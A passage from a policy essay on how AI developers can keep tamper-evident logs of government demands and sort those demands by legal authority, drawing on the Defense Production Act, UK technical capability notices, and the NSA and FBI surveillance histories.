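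A company can still use commitments without the government's cooperation. It enters each demand in its own log, with a random string, and sends the root to its witnesses on the usual schedule. If the roots appear every hour whether or not anything has happened, outsiders learn nothing about the demand, not even that it exists. A year of hourly roots takes up about 280 kilobytes. The log should also record when any secrecy requirement ends and who must check that it has. Judge Smith found that courts often forget sealed orders, which then stay secret indefinitely even though the secrecy was meant to be temporary.

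### Records of how people use a model

Recent guidance on AI companies' internal records is less demanding than these designs. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether they log all interactions with internal models and whether they search the logs for unusual patterns. They do not ask whether an outsider could detect a changed log. Laws in California and New York already call for large developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Adding the log's current root to each report would take almost no work, though quarterly reports would leave long gaps in which new entries could be changed undetected.

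For AI, a fingerprint of the model's weights is one of the most useful things to record. If an order covers one named model, investigators can use the fingerprint to check years later whether the company unlocked that model or a version with further training. The log should also record the model's settings, each session, and whether monitoring was on.

A fingerprint of a session proves that nobody has changed the transcript since the fingerprint was made, but not that the named model wrote the answers. To check that, an auditor with access to the same weights could rerun a sample of sessions and compare the results, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the model wrote the answers without revealing the weights. But the proofs that Frankle and colleagues tested in 2018 needed key files of hundreds of megabytes just for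 statements about one or two fingerprints of short messages, and an answer from a frontier model involves far more computation. The tools have improved since, but rerunning a sample is probably still more practical.

### What a log can miss

Cryptography cannot force people to record what happened. If an official telephones the chief executive and nobody writes it down, the log will omit the call even though every entry in it is intact. Crosby and Wallach's guarantees apply only after someone has correctly entered an event, and Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone cannot make a log match the real world.

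A company can narrow this gap by having the system release the credential for an unrestricted model only after the log has recorded the demand. Nobody can then use that route without leaving a record, but someone who copies the weights from a backup avoids the log. Records that other organizations keep for their own reasons can help here. For example, a cloud provider's bill may show heavy computing on a weekend when the developer's log shows no work.

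A government can also order the company to switch the log off. The hourly roots would then stop, and the witnesses would know that something was wrong, though not what. An order to keep the log running but omit one agency's sessions is harder to detect, because the roots keep appearing. Even if the company has to comply, the log can record the order's arrival. Someone who takes control of the system on Tuesday cannot change Monday's entries without contradicting the roots that the witnesses hold. The company should therefore log a demand as soon as it arrives, before management discusses how to respond.

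For the same reason, old entries would stay protected even if a government took the log's signing key, the secret code that marks an entry as the company's own. The government could still forge new entries. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) describes a case of a government demanding keys, in which the FBI obtained an order compelling an email provider to hand over its private encryption keys so that the FBI could intercept Edward Snowden's traffic.

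Seizure is a more basic problem. If agents take the only copy of a log, the outside roots prove that a log existed and would expose any changes if the agents returned it, but recovering the entries without its return would require another copy.

For models on classified government systems, such as Anthropic's unmonitored Claude Gov, the developer's records may end on the day of delivery. The developer can at least log the delivery, including the agreed terms and a fingerprint of the weights. An inspector general who later examines the agency's computers could then tell whether the agency had altered the model.

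Records of how the agency used the AI would have to come from the agency. Frankle and colleagues suggest applying their system to the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and has complained that it cannot independently check whether agencies obey its orders. An agency could similarly keep a log of its AI use on the classified network and file the log's root hashes with a court or a congressional committee. A developer cannot impose this, so it would require a law or a contract term that the agency accepts.

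### What to keep, and for how long

A company should treat records of decisions differently from records of use. Decision records include the demand, the technical change, the approvals and any objections. A thousand of them a year, at 100 kilobytes each with scanned documents, take up only 100 megabytes, so the company can keep them for decades. It should do so because inquiries may begin long after the people involved have left.

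Transcripts of what people did with a model are bulkier and far more sensitive. They can contain customers' secrets, unpublished research or working attack code. Keeping most of them for a few months may be enough, though sessions that took place under a government demand belong with the decision record. The company can keep the fingerprints after it deletes the transcripts. Fingerprints for all 133 million exchanges in Anthropic's filter incident would fit into about 4.3 gigabytes. Because a transcript can't be recreated from its fingerprint, the fingerprints would be useful only for checking copies that someone else had kept.

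The company should set its deletion schedule before any order arrives and automate it. Deletion that begins the week after an order will look like destruction of evidence and may be a crime.

Scheduled deletion need not weaken the log. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each entry can carry a flag marking it as important. The flag also appears on every branch of the Merkle tree that contains the entry, and the fingerprints cover the flags. The company can then delete a whole unflagged branch and keep only the fingerprint at its top, and a checker can confirm that the branch contained no flagged entries. Expiry dates could work the same way, with each branch marked with the latest expiry date among its entries. But if someone labels an agency's session as routine when it enters the log, the company will delete it on schedule and produce a valid proof that it deleted nothing flagged. The software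 should therefore set the label itself, using the number of the order that opened the session.

Over decades, the hash function that protects the records may also become insecure. Researchers usually find weaknesses in a hash function years before anyone can fully exploit them. Once they find one, the company should take new fingerprints of the old log with a stronger function and lodge them while the old ones are still reliable.

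### Who should hold copies

Only a few parties should hold the records themselves, although many can hold the fingerprints. One reasonable arrangement is to keep an encrypted copy at an outside law firm or audit firm and split the decryption key among three separate holders, so that any two can rebuild it. A government could still read the copy, but only by ordering two of them to hand over their shares. Secrecy orders may limit which outside parties the company can use, and storing the copy in another country exposes it to that country's legal demands as well. The agency that made the demand is a poor custodian, although the NSA once held letters on a company's behalf.

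Some people will object that a detailed log makes a government more powerful. Agents who seize it get an index of the company's most sensitive work. They also get a list of the employees who refused to cooperate, with their reasons, which officials could use to punish dissent.

Defenders of such logs reply that fingerprints reveal nothing by themselves, which is true only if the company adds a random string to each entry. Without one, anyone with the fingerprint of entry 3 can calculate the fingerprints of "Keyholder B approves" and "Keyholder B refuses" and see which matches. Frankle and colleagues add 256 random bits, which makes guessing hopeless. Even then, this protects only the copies held by witnesses, because the company's own log still contains the names and the reasons.

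A company can limit what agents could seize by leaving the most dangerous details out of the log. A keyholder who objects could write down her reasons, leave the text and the random string with her own lawyer, and enter only the commitment in the log. Agents who took the log would learn that she had objected but not why. Years later, she could reveal the text and prove that she wrote it at the time. But if she lost the text or the random string, the commitment would be worthless.

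Her name could stay out as well. Frankle and colleagues mention that judges could post orders anonymously using ring signatures, which prove that one member of a group signed something without showing which member. Keyholders could sign a protest the same way. A ring signature would not protect a keyholder who withheld her approval, because the list of those who approved would expose her. It works better when all five approve under orders and one of them also enters an anonymous protest, with her name inside the commitment so that she can claim it later. Her colleagues may still guess who protested, since there are only five keyholders.

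## Working out what a government can lawfully order an AI developer to do

Once a company has logged a demand, its lawyers have to work out what kind of demand it is. Two letters from the same department can look alike even though the company must obey one and may refuse the other. Six questions sort most of them:

1. Who signed the demand?
2. Which legal power does it name, and is that power in force?
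3. Whom does it bind?
4. What exactly does it require?
5. What is the penalty for refusing?
6. Does it take effect without a judge?

The letter that shut down Fable and Mythos in June 2026 is a useful test case. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It invoked the emerging technologies section of the 2018 export control law and required Anthropic to get a license before sharing either model with any foreign national. A willful violation of that law can bring 20 years in prison. The letter took effect on arrival because no judge had to approve it.

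These answers explain why Anthropic obeyed the same evening, although the second was disputable. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter controlled the models themselves, and expresses doubt that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Commerce withdrew the license requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic therefore made concessions to get the order lifted while its legal basis was still in doubt.

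### From a phone call to a court order

A company may agree to an informal request, but it has no legal duty to do so, and refusing is not an offense. Officials may still make things difficult for a company that refuses.

In a contract demand, the government acts as a customer. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. A company can reject new terms and lose the business. Its lawyers should still check the contract it has already signed, because many federal contracts let the contracting officer order some changes without the company's consent, while the standard terms for commercial products require both sides to agree. The government may also penalize a company beyond ending the business. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge later ruled that the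 designation was retaliation, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

An agency official can issue an administrative subpoena for records or testimony without a judge's approval, but if the company refuses, the agency normally has to ask a court to enforce it. Judges usually do so if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably specific and the records are relevant. The company gets a hearing before it faces a penalty for contempt, though it will often lose. A subpoena for records cannot make engineers build anything. An agency might argue that a file of model weights is a record, and the company would reply that subpoenas are for gathering evidence, not acquiring products.

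A court order binds the company as soon as the company receives it, unless the order sets a later date or a court suspends it. A company that disobeys usually can't defend itself by showing that the judge was wrong, so it has to appeal or ask for a suspension first. Judges grant some orders after hearing only from the government, so a judge's signature doesn't prove that anyone argued the company's side.

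| Demand | Who issues it | What it can require | Penalty for refusing | Binding before a judge acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Any official | Nothing | None in law | No |
| Contract demand | A contracting officer or department head | New terms, if the company agrees | Lost business, perhaps exclusion from other contracts | No |
| Administrative subpoena | An agency official | Records or testimony | Contempt, once a court has ordered compliance | Usually not |
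| Court order | A judge | What the judge has power to order | Contempt | A judge has already acted |
| DPA order | The president or an official with delegated power | Priority, acceptance of a contract, allocation of a service, or information | Up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine | Yes |

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed during the Korean War, comes closest to a general power to make a US company serve the military. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein examined the threat the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), explaining that whether the government can lawfully use the DPA this way depends on what it demands.

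Title I of the act gives the president three powers of compulsion. He can require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders, a power the government uses routinely, including for software. He can require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept and perform a contract. He can also allocate goods, services and facilities, deciding who gets them, how much they get, and on what conditions, as he thinks national defense requires. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. According to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, it has barely used the power since, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

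A government's power to compel a contract may extend beyond the developer. If a cloud company hosts a model and can supply it, the government could send the order to that company, and the developer's keyholders might never see it. A lawyer therefore has to ask whom an order binds, and a developer should require its cloud providers to tell it about government demands whenever the law allows.

Who signed an order can also affect whether it is lawful. Under a 2012 executive order, the Commerce Secretary holds the Title I powers over most goods and services outside fields such as food, energy and health. The Pentagon can place priority orders under a delegation from Commerce, but if only a defense official signed an order allocating an AI service, the company's lawyers should ask where that official got the power. A president can change these delegations, so the objection may only get the company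 a corrected order.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute ties these findings to controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so the government would probably argue that an order to one developer doesn't require them. If they were required, they would seem hard to make for software that a company can copy.

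Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information from companies. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The Associated Press covered the start of the safety test reports in Boak (2024), *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The government has since rescinded the order, but officials could use the same power to ask about a company's internal controls. They might request the approval rules, the audit log and the keyholders' names before they ask for a model. The act generally requires the government to keep such information confidential, which protects the company's secrets from competitors but does little to protect keyholders from the government.

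### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the DPA's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them, only to 11 December. One sentence in a stopgap spending act replaced the expiry date (Congressional Record, 2026). The extension left the Title I powers unchanged. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives the votes as 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House. The president signed the act on 2 September.

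Unless Congress extends it again, most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) will lapse within days. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, so another extension is likely. But the Congressional Research Service also counts two lapses in the past 40 years, the more recent in October and November 2025. A lawyer who receives a DPA order should check that the power was in force on the day the official signed it.

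A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would extend the act to 2031. It would let the president use Title I's priority and allocation powers only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so this limit would not stop a determined president, but it would require a public declaration first, which would help a company that wants demands on the record. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

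No Title I order forcing an AI developer to supply or change a model appears to have become public. The recent uses the Congressional Research Service listed in August involve medical supplies, munitions, minerals and energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the administration using the act in October to fund a gas pipeline, power lines and a refinery. Ordinary priority orders for AI services may well exist, since the Pentagon attaches priority ratings to much of what it buys and does not publicize each one. Hegseth never carried out his threat against Anthropic. Rozenshtein observes that he didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior.

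### Faster access to the same model

Suppose the Pentagon wants the same model every customer gets, on the usual terms, but wants its requests handled first when computing power is short. The government's case is simple because the priority power exists for this purpose. The company already supplies the service, so it cannot claim that the Pentagon is asking for a new product.

Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company must reject a priority order that it cannot fill by the delivery date, and must offer the earliest date it can meet. The company could also argue that an order for nearly all its computing power is an allocation of the service, which would need a different legal basis. These arguments about timing and quantity do not give it a reason to refuse altogether.

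The First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship, is barely relevant to a priority order, because the order changes only who is served first and leaves the model's answers the same. The Defense Production Act (DPA) also shields a company from damages claims when it delays other customers to comply with a valid order. An informal request does not provide that protection.

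### The same model without contractual limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was mainly about contract terms. The government would argue that removing a ban on autonomous weapons changes only the conditions of sale, because the model's weights and abilities stay the same. It could then rely on the allocation power, whose language about conditions is broad.

Anthropic would argue that its restrictions are part of the service. It sells no version without them, so the government is asking for a new product, and the DPA does not clearly let officials demand one. This argument is weaker if a company has already varied its terms for favored customers. Anthropic had done so for its Claude Gov models, permitting the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence (Lee, Loring and Ryan 2026, *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*). The government could say that the limits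 were always negotiable, although Anthropic could reply that it had never negotiated away the two that mattered.

The Commerce Department's rules help the company at first, whichever description applies. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a company may reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed," or one from a buyer who won't meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment." A company that receives such an order from the Pentagon should therefore check whether Commerce has also issued a direction. If it hasn't, the company can refuse in writing and cite the rule. The government then has to get a second department to sign a direction.

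Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein himself finds that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. The First Amendment probably favors the government too. The company would argue that the order forces it to assist with surveillance it has publicly condemned. But in 2006 the Supreme Court held that requiring law schools to admit military recruiters regulated the schools' conduct and left them free to say what they liked about the military. An AI company forced to sell on unwelcome terms could likewise keep criticizing those terms.

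### A retrained model without safeguards

The company's position is strongest if the government orders it to train the safeguards out of the model, because it would argue that the result is a product it has never made or sold. Baker argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly in the law. The Supreme Court has also grown skeptical of officials who find vast powers in vague statutes. It recently used this approach, known as the major questions doctrine, to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

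The government could reply that the DPA's definition of services includes the "development" of a critical technology item, which might cover retraining a model. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, already think they can make companies accept contracts for unfamiliar products. The DPA also expressly grants the power to compel production, unlike the older and vaguer statute that the FBI used against Apple in 2016. Still, Rozenshtein thinks courts may balk at making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

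If the Commerce Department overrides the rule that lets a company refuse orders for items it does not supply, the company can no longer refuse on that ground. It can still argue that the statute does not authorize the order, because a department cannot use its own regulations to claim a power that Congress never gave it.

Retraining also raises the most serious compelled-speech argument. A developer chooses examples and principles that shape its model's output, much as an editor chooses what to print. If those choices are expression, an order to reverse them makes the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The government could reply that a model on a classified network is used by a few officials, none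 of whom would mistake its answers for the company's opinions. Even if a court found protected speech, the government could still try to show that national defense justified the order. The outcome is hard to predict, and a company would be unwise to rely on this argument alone.

Lee and colleagues add the engineering argument that trained-in safeguards shape a model's behavior throughout, so removing them produces a different and less predictable system. This supports the claim that the retrained model is a new product, but it gives little indication of how hard that product is to make. A crude version might take a small team a few days of further training, while one reliable enough for military use would take much more work and testing.

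The government might not need to order retraining, because many developers already have a helpful-only model for their own tests. An order to hand over that model falls between the Pentagon's two possible demands. The government would argue that the model already exists, so nobody has to build anything. The company would reply that the rule concerns items "not supplied," and that it supplies this model to nobody. The company loses that defense once it gives a less restricted version to selected customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted, available to a limited group. The government could plausibly demand a model like that with an ordinary priority order.

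### Complying under protest

Bullock expects a company that disputes a DPA order to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which would stop the government from enforcing the demand while a judge considers it. Courts can sometimes grant one within days.

A company that refuses an order has to wait for the government to prosecute or sue. It may have excellent arguments, but its executives risk prison if the court rejects them. A company that complies and sues avoids that risk, and a written protest makes it harder for the government to claim later that the company agreed. It also looks more reasonable to a judge than a company that has defied a national security order.

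The strategy works better against an order to retrain a model than against an order to copy existing weights. The company can begin retraining and still get a ruling before it delivers anything. Copying weights may take an afternoon, and a judge who rules for the company a week later cannot be sure of getting every copy back, so the company has to reach a court before it complies. The Commerce Department's rules normally allow 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a priority order, depending on its rating, but an emergency order can shorten that to a few hours. Lawyers should use that time to prepare the court papers as well as the reply.

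### Britain's power to order a capability

UK law expressly allows something the DPA leaves in doubt, an order to build what a company has chosen not to build. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a technical capability notice requiring a communications company to build or maintain the means to carry out surveillance warrants, including the means to remove encryption the company applied itself. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and officials still need a separate warrant to get anyone's data. The company may not reveal the notice without permission. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had served one on Apple, seeking access to encrypted cloud data from users worldwide. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users and challenged the notice before a tribunal. The US director of national intelligence announced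 in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the Financial Times reported in October that ministers had issued a new one limited to British users. The law applies to telecommunications operators, a broad term that might cover a company offering a chatbot. Because of the secrecy rule, the public might not learn that an AI developer had received a notice.

### Matching the controls to the demand

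An order for faster access may require changing only one setting. Few people need to act, the legal case for refusing is weak, and an extra approver would add little beyond another witness. The company should concentrate on recording the order and making sure the faster access ends when the order does.

If the order removes contractual limits, there may be no technical step for keyholders to approve. An executive signs an amendment, and the same model can then be used for work that the old contract banned. The approval rules should therefore cover changes to the terms of use as well as to the model. A company that relied on its contract to prevent a use also needs a way to detect that use, which it may not have on a classified network.

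Retraining offers the most opportunities to apply internal controls. People have to prepare data, reserve computing power, run the training and test the result. Each stage can require its own approval and log entry, and many employees will learn roughly what the project is for. Some may resign or ask to be moved, which slows the work without anyone blocking it. The developer's lawyers also have time to take the order to a judge. This advantage will shrink as AI agents take over more of the training work.

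A helpful-only model that already exists removes most of these obstacles, since one engineer can unlock it once the approvals are in. A developer could delete each such model after the tests that needed it, so that a later order would require new work. As with deleting records, it would have to adopt that rule before any demand arrived. The rule would make safety testing slower and more expensive, and it would help less if the company kept a copy of the model from before its safety training, because that copy would need far less work than a new model. Those earlier copies need the same approvals as the finished model.

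## Getting an informal request put in writing under a named legal power

The six questions for sorting a demand apply to a written document, but many demands begin as a phone call, a remark at the end of a meeting, or a visit to someone the official already knows. The company needs a routine for getting these demands in writing that is simple enough for a nervous employee to follow late at night.

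### A procedure for the first call

The company should name one intake point, such as a duty lawyer with a published address and telephone number, and tell every employee to send government requests there. The rule has to cover the chief executive and employees with security clearances. In October 2001, staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, sought help from three large telephone companies by going to the cleared company officials they already dealt with. These contacts are used to helping the agency and keeping its secrets, so a government official in a hurry will call them first.

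Nobody acts on an oral request. The employee who takes the call explains that the company handles such requests in writing and gives the intake address. Within the hour, she logs who called, when, what they wanted and whether they mentioned any consequences. She does this even if the official never calls back, because an investigator may later want to know which requests officials dropped when asked to put them in writing.

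The duty lawyer replies the same day with what can be a short message: "You asked us on Tuesday for access to this model. Are we required to give it, or free to decline? Which law do you rely on? What exactly do you need, and until when? Who will sign the request?" If the official wants the request kept secret, the lawyer also asks for the legal basis for secrecy.

The most useful question is whether the company may decline. If the official says yes, the board has something to rely on if it refuses. If the answer is no, the official has to name a legal power. If the official never answers, the company still has its own letter as a record of the request written at the time.

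A company may also choose to help without being forced to. An authorized executive should then make that decision, record that the help was voluntary, and send the decision to the keyholders with the official's written request. Otherwise, an engineer may think the company was legally required to help.

Some requests are too urgent to wait for a letter. US law lets communications companies give the authorities customer data without legal process if they believe in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. An AI developer could use a similar test. Suppose the police want to know which customer has been asking a chatbot about a bomb that the police think will explode tonight. The duty lawyer and one executive could approve releasing that customer's details after a phone call, provided that the police send a written request within 24 hours. The company's internal auditors would review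 every use of the exception within a month.

The exception should never cover access to an unrestricted model or a copy of a model's weights, which the company couldn't take back if the promised letter never arrived.

### How seven companies answered the NSA

The fullest account of companies receiving requests like these is a classified working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), which became public in 2013. It covers the warrantless surveillance program that President George W. Bush authorized on 4 October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Under the program, the NSA could collect some communications on US soil without the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court order it would otherwise have needed.

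The agency needed access to private companies' networks, and its staff told the companies participation was voluntary. Between October 2001 and December 2006, it sent them 147 letters requesting assistance. The draft identifies each company only by a letter of the alphabet.

| Company | Letters | How it responded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | Agreed within days | Supplied call content until January 2007 |
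| B | 44 | Agreed within days | Supplied call content until January 2007 |
| C | 46 | Agreed within days, then in 2003 asked for a legal opinion and a directive to comply | Got a directive from the Attorney General and kept supplying call content until January 2007 |
| D | 11 | Gave minimal help | Supplied a little email content for some months in 2003 |
| E | 2 | Chief executive agreed, but the general counsel later declined | Did not support the program |
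| F | None | Asked for a letter from the Attorney General certifying that the program was legal | Did not take part |
| G | None | General counsel wanted advice from an outside lawyer | The NSA dropped the request |

Companies E, F and G never took part, and in each case lawyers had raised questions or objections. The clearest case is Company G, which made a routine request to consult an outside lawyer. The NSA's director, General Michael Hayden, needed White House approval before he could tell a company's outside lawyer about the program. The agency decided that the risk of telling more people outweighed anything G could provide, and it stopped seeking G's help.

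That calculation depended on the NSA having little need for G. Companies A, B and C together gave it access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States, and A alone accounted for 39%. The NSA would have been very unlikely to give up A's access because A's general counsel wanted a second opinion. A leading AI developer is probably closer to A's position than G's, since only a few companies make frontier models and an official may want a particular one.

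The chief executives of E and F were more willing to cooperate than their companies turned out to be. E's chief executive agreed in February 2002 to supply call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, but its general counsel eventually refused. The NSA heard in December 2002 that F's chief executive had agreed to join, but according to the NSA's general counsel, F stayed out because of concerns about liability. F's lawyers might have kept it out whatever letter the Attorney General sent. Still, both cases are good reasons to make the chief executive use the intake point like everyone else.

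### What the letters changed

The three large companies began helping before they had anything in writing. The NSA was receiving call content from A and B on 6 October 2001 and from C on 7 October, but Hayden's first letters were dated 16 October. The draft puts the first approach to the companies on 8 October, after the content had started to arrive, so at least one of these dates may be wrong. All three companies were already supplying calls under older legal authorities, which probably made it easy to start quickly. An AI developer with a working connection to an agency could be in the same position, where a conversation is enough to start a new use of that connection.

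In his first letters, Hayden told the companies that the president had authorized the assistance under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out presidential powers, and that the Attorney General agreed it was legal. He did not name a statute. If a lawyer asks which law an official is relying on and the official cites only the president's constitutional powers, the lawyer should suspect that no statute covers the request.

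Company C pressed harder. In June 2003 its general counsel and chief of staff, worried about liability, asked for a written opinion from the Attorney General that included a directive to comply. In a letter they received on 8 August, the Attorney General wrote that the request was a lawful use of the president's powers under Article II and directed C to comply.

The directive gave C better evidence that it had acted under instructions. But the Attorney General had cited the same disputed power as before, and nothing changed for the people whose calls C was supplying.

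A company lawyer who knew the federal wiretap law could have asked for a better document in 2001. The law lets a company assist without a court order if the Attorney General certifies in writing that none is required, and the certificate protects the company from lawsuits. The NSA Office of the Inspector General records that such certificates were issued to companies A, B and C on 24 January 2006, a few weeks after *The New York Times* revealed the program and two years before Congress gave the companies broader immunity.

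The letters were most revealing in March 2004. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that the law prohibited one part of the program, the bulk collection of internet metadata (records of who contacted whom, without the messages themselves). The White House Counsel signed the president's authorization of 11 March in place of the Attorney General.

NSA lawyers rewrote the letters to the companies for each renewal, and previous letters had cited the approval of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal officer. On 12 March the NSA wrote to the companies that the Counsel to the President had approved the program's form and legality. Any lawyer who compared that letter with the last one could have seen that it didn't mention the Attorney General's approval.

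No company is known to have stopped work or objected because of the change. The president withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk a week later, during a revolt inside the government in which senior Justice Department and FBI officials considered resigning. The company letters did not cause the withdrawal. But because each letter had to state who had approved the program, the NSA's lawyers could hide the change only by leaving out the usual sentence or writing something false. An AI developer can create the same pressure by asking identical questions about every request and renewal, so that a missing answer stands out.

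Someone at the company also has to keep the letters. Nobody at Company D had the clearance to store them, so the NSA kept them. D would have had to get the letters from the NSA if it later needed to prove what the agency had requested.

A developer that receives classified requests should have its own storage approved for classified material. If it doesn't, it can log the date, the signatory and the stated legal basis, as far as secrecy rules allow. It could also ask the agency for permission to keep a cryptographic hash of the letter combined with a random string.

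Secrecy about the legal basis also caused problems inside the NSA. David Addington, the vice president's counsel, drafted the president's authorizations and would not let most of the NSA's operational staff read them. The agency's inspector general identified this as a primary cause of two early violations by people who did not know the limits of the authorization. He also thought it strange that the NSA had to run a legally doubtful program on White House orders "without being told the underpinning legal theory." From March 2003, Hayden gave key managers a written explanation of what the authorization allowed. Keyholders who never see an order would also not know its limits.

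### From letters to court orders

After the *Times* article, one of the companies became uneasy about supplying telephone records on the president's authority alone. Justice Department lawyers had already concluded that the arrangement was legally supportable, but the company wanted a court to order it to hand them over. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court signed an order on 24 May 2006.

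The order gave the NSA essentially the same authority it had before, and the agency kept receiving the records without a break. But the court limited how many people could see them, required closer oversight by the Justice Department, and had to renew the order about every 90 days. Because a single company had insisted on being compelled, a judge now supervised a collection that had run for more than four years without one.

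A second change, in January 2007, reduced the surveillance itself. The court began to supervise the collection of foreign targets' calls and emails, and the number of foreign selectors (the telephone numbers and email addresses whose communications the NSA collected) fell by 73%, from 11,000 to 3,000. The NSA considered the arrangement unsustainable because it required so much paperwork. Congress replaced it with a more permissive law that August, and with a permanent one in 2008. The Justice Department had pushed for the court's order, which no company had requested, and had spent about 18 months finding a legal theory that the court would accept.

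The same court gave the same agency almost everything it wanted in one case and much less in the other. The most likely explanation is that the law set stricter conditions for reading messages than for collecting records about them. Requiring officials to make a formal demand limits them only as much as the law behind the demand does.

An AI developer that insists on a Defense Production Act order may gain little beyond a signed order it can challenge, because the act's language is broad and the government can issue the order without a judge's approval. It gains more from insisting on formal process when an agency wants its customers' private conversations, which the law protects more strictly.

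### Whether formality only makes surveillance look respectable

A skeptic can read the same history as evidence that paperwork mainly gave legal cover to what the NSA was already doing. The companies with the most valuable networks cooperated from the start. The letters reassured them, and court orders later made much of the same collection look normal.

Some officials valued the Attorney General's written certification of the President's Surveillance Program, though no law required it. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) is a joint review by the inspectors general of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, who interviewed about 200 people. Current and former Justice Department officials told them the certification gave the program "a sense of legitimacy." Alberto Gonzales, who had been White House Counsel and then Attorney General, thought it important for the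 cooperating companies to know that the Attorney General had approved. He added that, for "purely political considerations," the approval would also be useful if Congress or an inspector general ever investigated.

The skeptic is largely right about the letters to A, B and C. A company that wants to help can treat an official letter as a reason not to examine the request itself, and its keyholders will sign more readily once they hear that the Attorney General has approved. The skeptic is only partly right about the court order for telephone records. The order brought real oversight, but it also lent a judge's authority to a program that the statute had never allowed, according to a 2015 federal appeals court ruling.

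The objection does not explain why Companies E, F and G stayed out. It also assumes that informal collection would have ended sooner without the paperwork, but nothing in the companies' behavior before 2006 suggests it would have. Company C would probably have kept supplying calls without its directive.

A developer can reduce the risk by treating a letter as the start of its legal review. Keyholders should also find out whether a judge has approved the request, so nobody mistakes an official's opinion of his own powers for a court ruling.

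### When companies accept a promise of paperwork

Around the same time, the FBI was getting telephone records by sending letters that promised legal process later. Its agents normally needed a national security letter, which only certain officials could sign. Staff in a counterterrorism unit had no authority to sign one. Between March 2003 and December 2005, they instead sent at least 739 "exigent letters" to three telephone companies, asking for records on about 3,000 numbers. In nearly all of these letters, they assured the companies that subpoenas were already with a US attorney's office and would follow as soon as possible.

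*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, reports that many of these assurances were untrue. In many cases no subpoena ever arrived, and in some nobody had asked for one. Some of the letters did not concern emergencies, and the FBI could not later connect every letter to an open investigation, although its rules required such a link.

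FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004, but the bureau did not order it stopped for more than two years. In 2006, officials instead signed 11 blanket national security letters to cover records the bureau already had.

The companies had grown close to the FBI. They worked for it under contract, and from 2003 to 2007 they placed employees in its offices. Agents sometimes asked for records by email, by phone or in person, and company employees gave them "sneak peeks" at records without any legal process.

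An AI developer that stations engineers at an agency should expect similar habits to form. Those engineers should send every new request to the company's intake point, even if the person asking sits at the next desk.

The companies could have limited the damage by refusing a unit's next emergency request while the paperwork for an earlier one was more than 30 days late. The FBI unit averaged about five exigent letters a week, so this rule would have blocked it within weeks of its first broken promise. The companies might then have refused a request in a real emergency, so the duty lawyer would need discretion to make an exception. But the bureau would have had a strong reason to send its subpoenas on time.

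Even these defective letters left investigators much more evidence than a sneak peek does. Their dates and signatures let the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General trace the practice to 32 current or former employees and interview 31 of them.

### The NSA's requests to AI developers in 2026

In late 2026 the NSA was again making secret requests of private companies, this time asking AI developers to pause research into whether AI can find weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the administration asked for the pause after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results.

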